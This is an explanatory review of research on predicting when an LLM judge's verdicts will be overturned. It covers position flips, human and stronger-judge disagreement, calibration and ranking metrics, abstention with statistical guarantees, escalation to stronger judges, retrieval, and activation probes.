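# Can a model learn to predict where its own evaluations will later be overturned?

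## What it means for a grader's verdict to be overturned

AI developers routinely use one language model to grade the work of another. Researchers call the grading model a judge, or grader, and its output on a single case a verdict. The judge receives a question, one or more answers and written instructions for grading. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it gives one answer a number, often from 1 to 10. It can also mark an answer correct or incorrect, sometimes with the help of a reference answer.

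*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists two main uses for these verdicts: ranking models on benchmarks and public leaderboards, and training reward models, whose scores are then used to train other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds the monitoring of AI agents, where a judge checks whether an agent follows the rules set for it. People check few individual verdicts, so a wrong one can pass straight into a ranking or a training run. This is why there is interest in error predictors, meaning anything trained to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong or overturned. What a predictor learns depends on who or what overturns the verdicts.

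### Four ways a verdict can fall

A later evaluation overturns a verdict if it contradicts the verdict and is either more trusted or conducted differently. Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Answer A gives 24 in one line, with no explanation. Answer B gives 20 with a page of clear explanation, and the judge picks B.

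The same judge may reverse its verdict when it is run again, when its instructions are reworded, or when the two answers swap places. A reversal caused by swapping the answers is called a position flip. Yagubyan ran two OpenAI models fifty times each on 29 closely matched pairs, shuffling the order of the answers, and found that on average 13.6% of runs went against the model's own majority choice. If the judge in the example picks B every time, its verdict stands.

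A verdict may also be overturned when most human raters disagree with the judge. In the example, most raters might skip the arithmetic and prefer the fuller explanation, in which case the verdict stands again. A stronger judge may also disagree, and in the example it does, picking A. A test or a proof may also settle the matter, as when a programmer runs the code or a computer checks each step of a proof. In the example, counting factors settles how many zeros 100! ends in. Each final zero needs a factor of 5 and a factor of 2, and there are more 2s than 5s. Twenty numbers up to 100 are multiples of 5, and four of those are multiples of 25 and supply a second 5, which makes 24 zeros. Answer A is therefore right, and the verdict is overturned.

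So the same verdict is upheld by two evaluations and overturned by two others, and an error predictor would learn to rate it safe or unsafe depending on which kind of outcome it was trained on. Results for real judges also differ by the kind of check. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that almost always repeated their own verdicts on a rerun but strongly favoured answers in one position. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so a predictor of rerun reversals would rate all its verdicts safe. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 in agreement with human preferences on one benchmark but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness.

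Position flips carry some information about correctness. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) found that four small judges matched the JudgeBench reference on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers left the verdict unchanged, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed the verdict. A flip is therefore a reason to doubt a verdict, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the verdict is right, since 31–40% of the unchanged verdicts were also wrong.

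A stronger judge's disagreement is better evidence of an error on some benchmarks than on others. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text, with OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who saw neither the labels nor the judges' outputs then assessed the items on which the two disagreed. On JudgeBench, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 items and with JEV on one. On RewardBench, a benchmark of more ordinary preferences, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 17 items and with JEV on 5, and was undecided on 7. A predictor trained on GPT-6's disagreements with JEV would also learn from the mistaken ones, and it would have no examples of errors that both judges share.

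The reference label can also be wrong, as in the example, where the human majority is mistaken. Li and colleagues reviewed 26 items in HaluEval, a benchmark of supported and invented answers, on which both judges had been marked wrong, and found that 24 had labels the evidence did not support. On the 240 answers in that part of the audit, correcting the labels reduced JEV's errors from 30 to 10. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports, from human relabelling, that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label among their accepted answers. An error predictor trained on such data may become good at finding bad labels, which is useful but different from predicting the grader's mistakes.

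### Levels of self-assessment

In the earlier example, the judge's choice of B is its verdict, which is the first level. The judge may also give a probability of 0.8 that B is the better answer, and this confidence is the second level. The judge's self-estimate is the chance of error implied by the stated probability alone, which here is 0.2.

The third level is confidence in the 0.8. Two judges could both give this figure with different evidence behind it. The first has a record of hundreds of past cases, in which its verdicts on problems of this kind held up about four times in five. The second has no such record, and its 0.8 is the average of two equally likely possibilities, that its verdicts hold up 95% of the time or 65% of the time. For a single bet on answer B, the two figures are equivalent. But a few dozen checked cases would move the second judge's figure towards 0.95 or 0.65,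 and would barely change the first's.

Psychologists have studied the same levels in people. In *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023) asked participants which of two squares held more dots, whether their confidence in that answer was low or high, and whether their confidence in that rating was low or high. The third answer helped to show which confidence ratings to trust. But the second and third answers together behaved just like a single confidence rating on a four-point scale, so the third level may be no more than a finer-grained version of the second.

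*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a second-level judge, or meta-judge, as a model that receives the question, the answers and the first judge's evaluation, then validates or corrects that evaluation. It can use information that the first judge lacked. In the example, it might detect that answer B left out the multiples of 25.

### How to score an error predictor

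For each verdict, an error predictor estimates the probability that a later evaluation will overturn it. These estimates should have both absolute and relative accuracy, which *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes.

Absolute accuracy, or calibration, is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is calibrated, about 30% of the verdicts it gives a 0.3 probability of being overturned will be overturned. Relative accuracy is how well the predictor ranks verdicts by how likely they are to be overturned. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random overturned verdict gets a higher prediction than a random upheld one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

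The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that a verdict will be overturned, and *y* is 1 if it was overturned and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

Here is an invented predictor at work on ten verdicts, five of which later fall.

| Verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
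| Stated chance of falling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Outcome | held | fell | held | held | fell | fell | held | fell | fell | held |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated, since two of the five verdicts it gave a 0.4 probability of being overturned were overturned, as were three of the five it gave 0.6. But it ranks verdicts poorly. There are 25 ways to pair an overturned verdict with an upheld one. The predictor gives the overturned verdict the higher probability in 9 of these pairs and ties in 12, so its AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5.

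A different predictor looks at the same ten verdicts.

| Verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of falling | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Outcome | held | fell | held | held | fell | fell | held | fell | fell | held |

Now 24 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.96. The one error is that verdict 5, which was overturned, has a lower number than verdict 3, which stood. But the numbers are far too low as probabilities, averaging 0.14 when half of the verdicts were overturned. The Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than always predicting 0.5 and worse than the predictor that could hardly rank the verdicts.

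Whether poor calibration or poor ranking matters more depends on the job. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. At 50% coverage, the calibrated predictor keeps verdicts 1 to 5, two of which are overturned. The good ranker keeps verdicts 1, 4, 5, 7 and 10, one of which is overturned. But if an operator sends every verdict with a stated risk above 0.5 to human review, the good ranker flags none, and all five bad verdicts get through. With enough checked cases, the operator can fix this by rescaling the stated risks without changing their order, but that kind of rescaling can't fix a bad ranking.

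Selective prediction does not require a stated probability. Under the strict consensus rule in *Rehearse* (2026), a paper on automated research, the judge compares each pair in both orders and abstains when the two verdicts differ. A common test of a risk score is the error rate at fixed coverage. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) assigned risk scores to a judge panel's verdicts on multiple-choice exam questions. The panel's majority was wrong on 23% of all cases and on 6% of the half ranked safest.

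Errors in the labels affect all these measures. On HaluEval's supplied labels, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 had a worse Brier score than JEV, 0.213 against 0.196, while the two ranked their own errors about equally well. On the 240 audited answers, with corrected labels, GPT-6 had the better score, 0.032 against 0.062.

The obvious input to an error predictor is the judge's stated confidence. Another is the judge's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the model stays unchanged. Shaik and colleagues use a typical probe, which computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Here *h* is the list of activations just before the verdict, *w* is a learned list of weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result serves as a probability.

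### What a stack of layers can do

A developer can add a layer that assesses the error predictor, then another that assesses that layer, and so on. Let *p*₀ be the first estimate of the probability that a verdict will be overturned, and *p*ₖ the estimate after *k* further layers.

The stack converges if its estimates approach a single value, meaning that for any tolerance, however small, all estimates after some layer stay within that tolerance of the value. Convergence does not guarantee that this value is correct. If each layer replaces *p* with 0.2 + 0.5*p*, an estimate that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and approaches 0.4. One that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, and also approaches 0.4. The limit is useless because every case ends up with the same number, whatever the evidence was at the start.

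The stack oscillates if the estimates keep moving between separated values. For example, if each layer replaces *p* with 1 − *p*, as if the layer below were always wrong, an estimate that starts at 0.2 will keep alternating between 0.2 and 0.8. Swings that shrink towards a single value, such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.35, 0.425, count as convergence. If the layers give verdicts instead of probabilities, a converging stack eventually stops changing its verdict, while an oscillating one keeps returning to a verdict it had dropped.

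A layer adds noise if it changes the estimates in ways unrelated to whether the verdict will be overturned. In the simplest case, it adds a random error to *p* that averages zero and is independent of both *p* and the outcome. The expected Brier score then rises by the variance of that error. Random shifts of 0.1 up or down have a variance of 0.01, which raises the score of the calibrated predictor above from 0.24 to 0.25, the same as always predicting 0.5. When a layer revises verdicts, the sign of noise is that verdicts change but later evaluations overturn as many as before.

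Noise and convergence can occur together, which is worse than either alone. In the converging stack above, each layer halves the gap between any two cases. If the layers are exact, the cases stay in order, but after a few layers the gaps are so small that slight noise scrambles the order. How much noise an extra layer adds has to be measured. In the dot experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that confidence ratings were noisier than the decisions, but that judgements about those ratings added no further noise.

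## A judge that abstains when it expects people to disagree

A judge's confidence can serve as an error predictor, but someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed a way to make that decision with a statistical guarantee. In their work, a human majority overturns a verdict by preferring the other answer. The judge practises selective prediction on pairs of answers, giving a verdict only if its confidence, a number from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold λ. The user picks a tolerable rate of disagreement, α, and the method looks for a λ that satisfies

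P(verdict = human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, people should agree with at least 90% of the verdicts the judge gives. A finite sample can't guarantee this, so the user also picks δ, the largest acceptable chance of choosing a λ that breaks the condition. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and chose λ using a few hundred human-labeled comparisons. A judge that always abstains would never break the condition, so the method should be judged by how much coverage it keeps.

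### Choosing the threshold

The obvious choice is the lowest λ at which people disagreed with no more than a share α of the labelled verdicts. But the rate in a small sample can easily be lower than the true rate. Jung and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. Suppose that *n* labelled verdicts have a confidence of at least λ, and that people disagreed with *k* of them. The bound is the largest true rate *R* that satisfies

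Σ C(*n*, *i*) *R*ⁱ (1 − *R*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*.

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements if the true rate is *R*.

With *n* = 100 and *k* = 5, the observed disagreement rate is 5%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of five or fewer disagreements would be 0.058. This is less than δ = 0.1, so the data rule out a rate of 10%. At a true rate of 9%, the chance would be 0.105, so the data do not rule out 9%. The chance equals 0.1 at a true rate of about 9.1%, which is the upper bound. This bound is below α = 0.1, so the threshold passes. With six disagreements, the bound would be 10.3% and the threshold would fail.

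If there are no disagreements, the formula reduces to *R* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*), so even then it takes at least 22 verdicts to bring the bound below 10%.

Each threshold has some chance of passing when it shouldn't, so trying many makes it more likely that a bad one passes. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, which makes every test stricter. Fixed sequence testing avoids the stricter tests by trying the thresholds in a preset order, from highest to lowest, and stopping at the first failure. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. Here is an invented search with α = δ = 0.1.

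| λ | Verdicts at or above λ | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% | pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | pass |
| 0.85 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 11.6% | fail, stop |

The method chooses 0.90, even though the observed disagreement rate at 0.85 is also below 10%. Starting from the highest threshold works well only if disagreement becomes more common as confidence falls. If people often reject the judge's most confident verdicts, the search fails at the highest threshold and the judge abstains on everything.

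### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its verdict. Another is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. Jung and colleagues found that both were too high when they tested GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed agreement, was about 0.22 for both. The AUROC was 0.64 for the model's probability and 0.55 for the written number, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

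Their alternative, called Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge several times, usually five. Each prompt contains five example comparisons with the preferences of one human annotator, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose in the new case. The method then averages the probabilities. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the verdict is A, with a confidence of 0.7. When a dataset has only one label per comparison, the prompts use that label and differ only in their examples.

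On AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 0.095 and raised its AUROC to 0.72, but simulating people may not have caused the improvement. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.71, so most of the gain did not depend on real preferences. Real labels mattered more for ranking on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, where the AUROC was 0.76 with real labels and 0.73 with either random labels or the model's own probability.

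The abstentions follow human disagreement to some extent. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority where the system abstained, and 90% where it gave a verdict. The comparisons it abstained on and those it judged did not differ significantly in how similar the answers were in length or wording. But 82% is substantial agreement, so the system also abstained on many cases that people found fairly clear.

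### Passing doubtful cases to stronger judges

A cheap judge can pass a doubtful case to a stronger one instead of abstaining. Jung and colleagues' system starts with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and passes doubtful cases to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. It abstains only if all three lack confidence.

The method sets each judge's threshold separately, using only the labelled cases that earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, the search for each threshold uses δ/3 in place of δ. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within α if all three do. The chance that at least one exceeds α is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ. This makes the test stricter for each judge, so a perfect record now needs 33 verdicts to pass instead of 22. Escalation cannot correct the cheap judge's confident mistakes, because those cases never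 reach the stronger judges.

The experiments used TL;DR, about 5,200 real user conversations from ChatArena, and Auto-J (a benchmark for testing judges). Jung and colleagues randomly split each dataset 1,000 times, using one part to set thresholds and the other for testing. Each cell below gives coverage, then the share of splits in which agreement with people reached the target.

| Method | TL;DR, target 90% | ChatArena, target 85% | Auto-J, target 80% |
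|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, never abstains | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4, λ set to 1 − α | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 72.0% / 2.4% |
| GPT-4, λ from the observed rate | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% |
| Three judges, λ set to 1 − α | 64.6% / 0% | 79.7% / 0.3% | 84.4% / 0.8% |
| Three judges, λ from the upper bound | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

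Setting λ to 1 − α assumes the judge's confidence is accurate, and it usually misses the target. Using the observed rate meets the target only about half the time. Using the upper bound meets it in just over 90% of splits, as δ = 0.1 requires, with coverage similar to GPT-4's with the observed rate.

The version submitted to the ICLR conference, *Trust or Escalate* (2025), also gives the agreement rates behind these results. They averaged 90.9% on TL;DR, 86.2% on ChatArena and 82.1% on Auto-J. The worst of the 1,000 splits gave 88.6%, 84.3% and 79.3%, so the misses were small. Higher targets reduced coverage, which on TL;DR fell from 78% at a target of 80% to 29% at a target of 95%.

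Using more prompts reduces the savings. With one prompt per judge and a target of 80% on ChatArena, the three judges covered 78% of cases and cost about a fifth as much as running GPT-4 once on every case. At a target of 85%, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%, but raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of a single GPT-4 run.

### What the guarantee covers

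The guarantee applies to the average over all the verdicts the system gives, not to each verdict. Suppose half of those verdicts are about casual conversation, where people disagree with 2%, and half are about mathematics, where they disagree with 18%. The average disagreement is 10%, so the system meets a 90% agreement target even though it does much worse in mathematics. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so a mistake that most raters share counts as a success.

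New cases also have to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The system still met its target in more than 90% of splits, though coverage at a 90% target was 32%, compared with 48% without the shift. Both groups came from ChatArena, so this is weak evidence about how the system would perform on a new kind of task.

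Later methods offer similar-sounding but weaker guarantees. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) controls the error rate on average over possible calibration sets, the labelled samples used to choose the threshold. It adds 1 − α to a total for each wrong verdict above the threshold, subtracts α for each correct one, and requires the total to be −1 or lower. In the invented search above, λ = 0.85 gives 12 × 0.9 − 138 × 0.1 = −3, so SCOPE would accept a threshold that the upper bound rejects. This allows more coverage, but the probability of drawing a calibration set that leaves the error rate above α can exceed δ.

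*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts an abstention as no error and averages errors over all cases. A judge that answers 20 of 100 cases and gets 10 wrong would have a risk of 10%, although half of its verdicts are wrong. A user who relies on individual verdicts needs the error rate among the answered cases.

### Retrieval as a third option

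Abstaining makes sense if people would disagree about a case, but a judge may also be unsure because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026) adds a web search for such cases. Its judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and gives a verdict if its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise, the system searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. The judge then gives its new verdict if it meets a second threshold, and abstains if it doesn't.

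Here a verdict is overturned when it conflicts with a reference answer rather than a human preference. Another model checks whether the judged answer means the same as the reference. Badshah and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both answered and judged, retrieval raised coverage at a 20% target error rate from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 3% to 100% on PopQA. The judge could rule on every PopQA question because its error rate with retrieval was only 12% before any abstention. At a 5% target, coverage was 12% on TriviaQA and about zero on the other three datasets.

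Control experiments on two datasets help separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of asking again. The table shows coverage at the 20% target.

| Version | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no retrieval | 59% | 5% |
| Judge reviews its own verdict, no new evidence | 60% | 7% |
| Retrieval prompt with the evidence left blank | 83% | 57% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 74% |
| Retrieval, with stricter threshold selection | 93% | 30% |

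Self-review without new evidence achieved almost nothing. But on HotpotQA, the blank version accounts for 52 of the 69 percentage points gained, so much of the improvement seems to come from the change of prompt. This casts doubt on Badshah and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come from the retrieved evidence.

The last row concerns the formal guarantee. The main results come from searching many pairs of thresholds and choosing the pair with the highest coverage, without correcting for the number tried. The observed error rates stayed within their targets, but the guarantee holds only for a pair fixed in advance. A Bonferroni correction restores it for the chosen pair but reduces coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues point out that this correction is very conservative because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases.

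Retrieval also adds a source of drift, because search results change. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. Many of the top results had changed, but error rates under the old thresholds stayed within their targets. On 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, the retrieved evidence made the judge less certain, and the second threshold can then lead it to abstain.

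### Why rescaling confidence does not help

For a given judge and error target, coverage depends mainly on how well the judge's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a model is right on a share *a* of all cases, the ideal system makes no errors up to coverage *a*. At a higher coverage *c*, its accuracy on the accepted cases is *a*/*c*.

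On ChatArena, GPT-4 with five simulated annotators agreed with people on 78.5% of all cases. Under an ideal ranking, its verdicts would reach 90% agreement at a coverage of 0.785/0.9, or 87%. The three-judge system covered 48% at that target, and the difference is a rough measure of how far the judges fell short of an ideal ranking.

A better confidence score could not close the whole gap. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to label noise, the model's limits, ranking errors, small samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift. In their image experiments, label noise and weak models both caused large gaps, and stronger distribution shifts widened them. But once the judge and the labels are fixed, a better confidence score can reduce the part of the gap that comes from ranking errors.

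Rescaling can't raise coverage either, because it can't fix a bad ranking. Suppose a developer squares every confidence value in the invented search, so that 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. The search would stop at the same place, with λ = 0.81 instead of 0.90, and the judge would give the same verdicts.

The same applies to temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It can't change the order of the confidence values when there are only two possible answers, though it can change the order slightly when there are more. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal system almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it can reorder the cases.

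Averaging over prompts can do the same for a judge. In SCOPE, Badshah and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the two probabilities. If answer A gets 0.95 in one order and 0.35 in the other, its average is 0.65, so the judge's confidence falls sharply when its verdict depends on position. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, this gave an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for checking only whether the verdict flipped and 0.60 for Simulated Annotators, which needed five prompts instead of two.

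Confidence can also come from the judge's activations. In the retrieval experiments, a fine-tuned adapter learned a confidence score from these activations, which raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a 10% error target. Such gains are possible whenever a second model can predict mistakes that the judge's confidence doesn't reflect. Rabanser and Papernot connect this situation to failures of multicalibration.

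The ranking gets worse when a judge has to choose among many answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter threshold led to lower agreement with people than a looser one. This should never happen under a perfect ranking, and happens about half the time under a random one. For Qwen2.5-72B choosing among summaries, the figure rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with twenty. To fix this, they have the judge narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then either pick one or abstain. Within the shortlist, the figure was at most 2%. If the shortlist omits the human favourite in at most 5% of cases, and the final choice is wrong in at most 5% of the rest, agreement is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This bound also assumes that the shortlist is no less reliable when the judge is confident enough to choose than it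 is overall.

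## Predicting a judge's errors and reversals from its activations

Researchers trained models to predict their own mistakes before models were widely used as judges. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods. In the first, the model proposed an answer to a question, then read it back and gave the probability that it was true. In the second, the model saw only the question and estimated the probability that it would answer correctly. To train this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. They fine-tuned the whole model together with a new output for the estimate.

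After training on trivia questions, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks outside its training, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage to 0.93 for arithmetic. On the word-guessing task, nearly all the estimates were too low, and the Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

A probe takes less compute to train, because only its own weights are updated. Researchers have used probes to predict a judge's wrong verdicts and its position flips.

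### A probe for wrong verdicts

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to estimate the chance that a pairwise verdict is correct, meaning that it matches a benchmark's label. They trained the probes on 4,000 pairs from the PPE benchmark. Human preferences supplied the labels for half of the pairs, and objective checks in areas such as science, mathematics and coding supplied the rest.

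The probe reads the activations at the last token of the judge's output, from a layer near the middle of the network. It estimates the probability that the verdict is correct by taking a weighted sum of these activations and clipping it to between 0 and 1. Training minimises the Brier score of these estimates. The prompt also included an instruction to mention any doubts in the reasoning, so the activations could reflect doubts the judge had already written down.

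Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges. Six had a conventional design: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, and a version of each fine-tuned for judging. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, use only part of their network for each token. The researchers compared the probe with the confidence the judge stated in writing, and with repeated sampling, in which they ran the judge ten times, took the most common verdict and used its share of the runs as the confidence. Repeated sampling takes about ten times as much compute as a single run with a probe.

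The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the six conventional judges. Lower is better.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, objective labels | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

On PPE pairs held out of training, the probe's error was less than half that of stated confidence. The probe also did well on JudgeBench, which was not used in training. The results for GPT-OSS-20B were weaker. Repeated sampling had a lower calibration error than the probe on JudgeBench and on PPE's objective labels.

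### Too cautious on RewardBench

On RewardBench the ranking reversed, and the probe had the largest error of the three methods. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark being easy. The eight judges were right on 86% of RewardBench pairs on average, compared with 67% on JudgeBench, so a judge that always sounds confident looks well calibrated on RewardBench. The probe's estimates were too low, but Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution is useful in fields such as medicine and law, where a confident mistake is harmful.

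The figures for one judge, the fine-tuned Llama 8B, suggest a less favorable explanation. The judge was right on 55% of JudgeBench pairs and 84% of RewardBench pairs, but neither its stated confidence nor the probe's estimates seem to have changed much between the two. The stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench, which is what one would expect if it averaged a little over 0.8 on both. The probe's calibration errors were 0.135 and 0.190. If the probe was overconfident on JudgeBench and underconfident on RewardBench, its estimates averaged about 0.68 and 0.65, fairly close to the judge's accuracy of about 60% on PPE.

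The choice of training loss also affects how cautious a probe is. With Llama 70B, training on cross-entropy instead of the Brier score lowered the error on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on JudgeBench from 0.062 to 0.218. An operator who moves a probe to easier or harder cases therefore needs some new labels to reset its general level of confidence.

### Better calibration, similar ranking

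A predictor that always gives the judge's average accuracy can be well calibrated, even though it gives every verdict the same score. The probe could learn that average from its 4,000 labels, while stated confidence and repeated sampling used no labels. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from learning the average alone.

Radharapu and colleagues' AUROC results on JudgeBench, reported for seven of the judges, support this reading. AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probe and from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. The probe's AUROC was higher for six judges, but by at most 0.02 for five of them. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B.

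The same pattern appears in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe and a forecasting model's stated confidence had almost identical AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had half the calibration error. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated confidence might have corrected much of this overconfidence without access to activations.

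For a judge that abstains when unsure, ranking matters more than calibration, and probes have had mixed results. In experiments on factual questions, Badshah and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, on the judge's last-layer activations. At a 15% error target, coverage on Natural Questions was 42% with the probe and 24% with the judge's output probabilities. At the strictest targets, the probe did worse than the output probabilities.

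### A probe for position flips

Finding a position flip normally takes a second run with the answers swapped, which doubles the compute needed for judging. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from the first run alone. The evaluation that can overturn the first verdict is the same judge's verdict on the swapped pair, so the training labels require no human raters or reference answers.

The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Each wrote brief reasoning, a confidence from 0 to 100 and then a one-token verdict, and the probe read the activations just before that token. All four judges gave usable verdicts in both orders for 534 of the 620 JudgeBench pairs. Shaik and colleagues kept variants of the same question together when they split the data, so the probe could not do well by recognising a question from its training set.

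They compared the probe with a baseline that used no activations and instead combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two possible verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer the judge picked.

| Judge | JudgeBench pairs that flipped | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe AUROC on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
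| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was between 0.621 and 0.850, a gain of 0.062 to 0.113 over the baseline. The probe's usefulness depends on the judge. For Qwen3-8B, its Brier score was 0.150, compared with 0.234 for always predicting the average flip rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe barely improved on that prediction, scoring 0.234 compared with 0.241.

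The last column shows results on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench. Shaik and colleagues trained the probe on JudgeBench and applied it to MT-Bench without adjustment. It kept its ranking ability even though flips were much rarer on MT-Bench, at 17% to 38% of comparisons. This is better evidence that the probe generalizes than a test on more JudgeBench pairs would be. However, the prompt was the same for both benchmarks, so it's unclear how well the probe would work with a new one.

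Such a probe could succeed just by detecting which answer the judge is about to pick, because a judge that favours whichever answer comes first will often flip after picking the first answer and seldom after picking the second. The activations just before the verdict may already reveal that choice. Shaik and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC using only comparisons between cases in which the judge had picked the same answer. Qwen3-8B's figure fell from 0.850 to 0.785, so the choice did explain some of the probe's success. But the baseline fell further, and the probe's lead over it grew to between 0.108 and 0.126 across the four judges.

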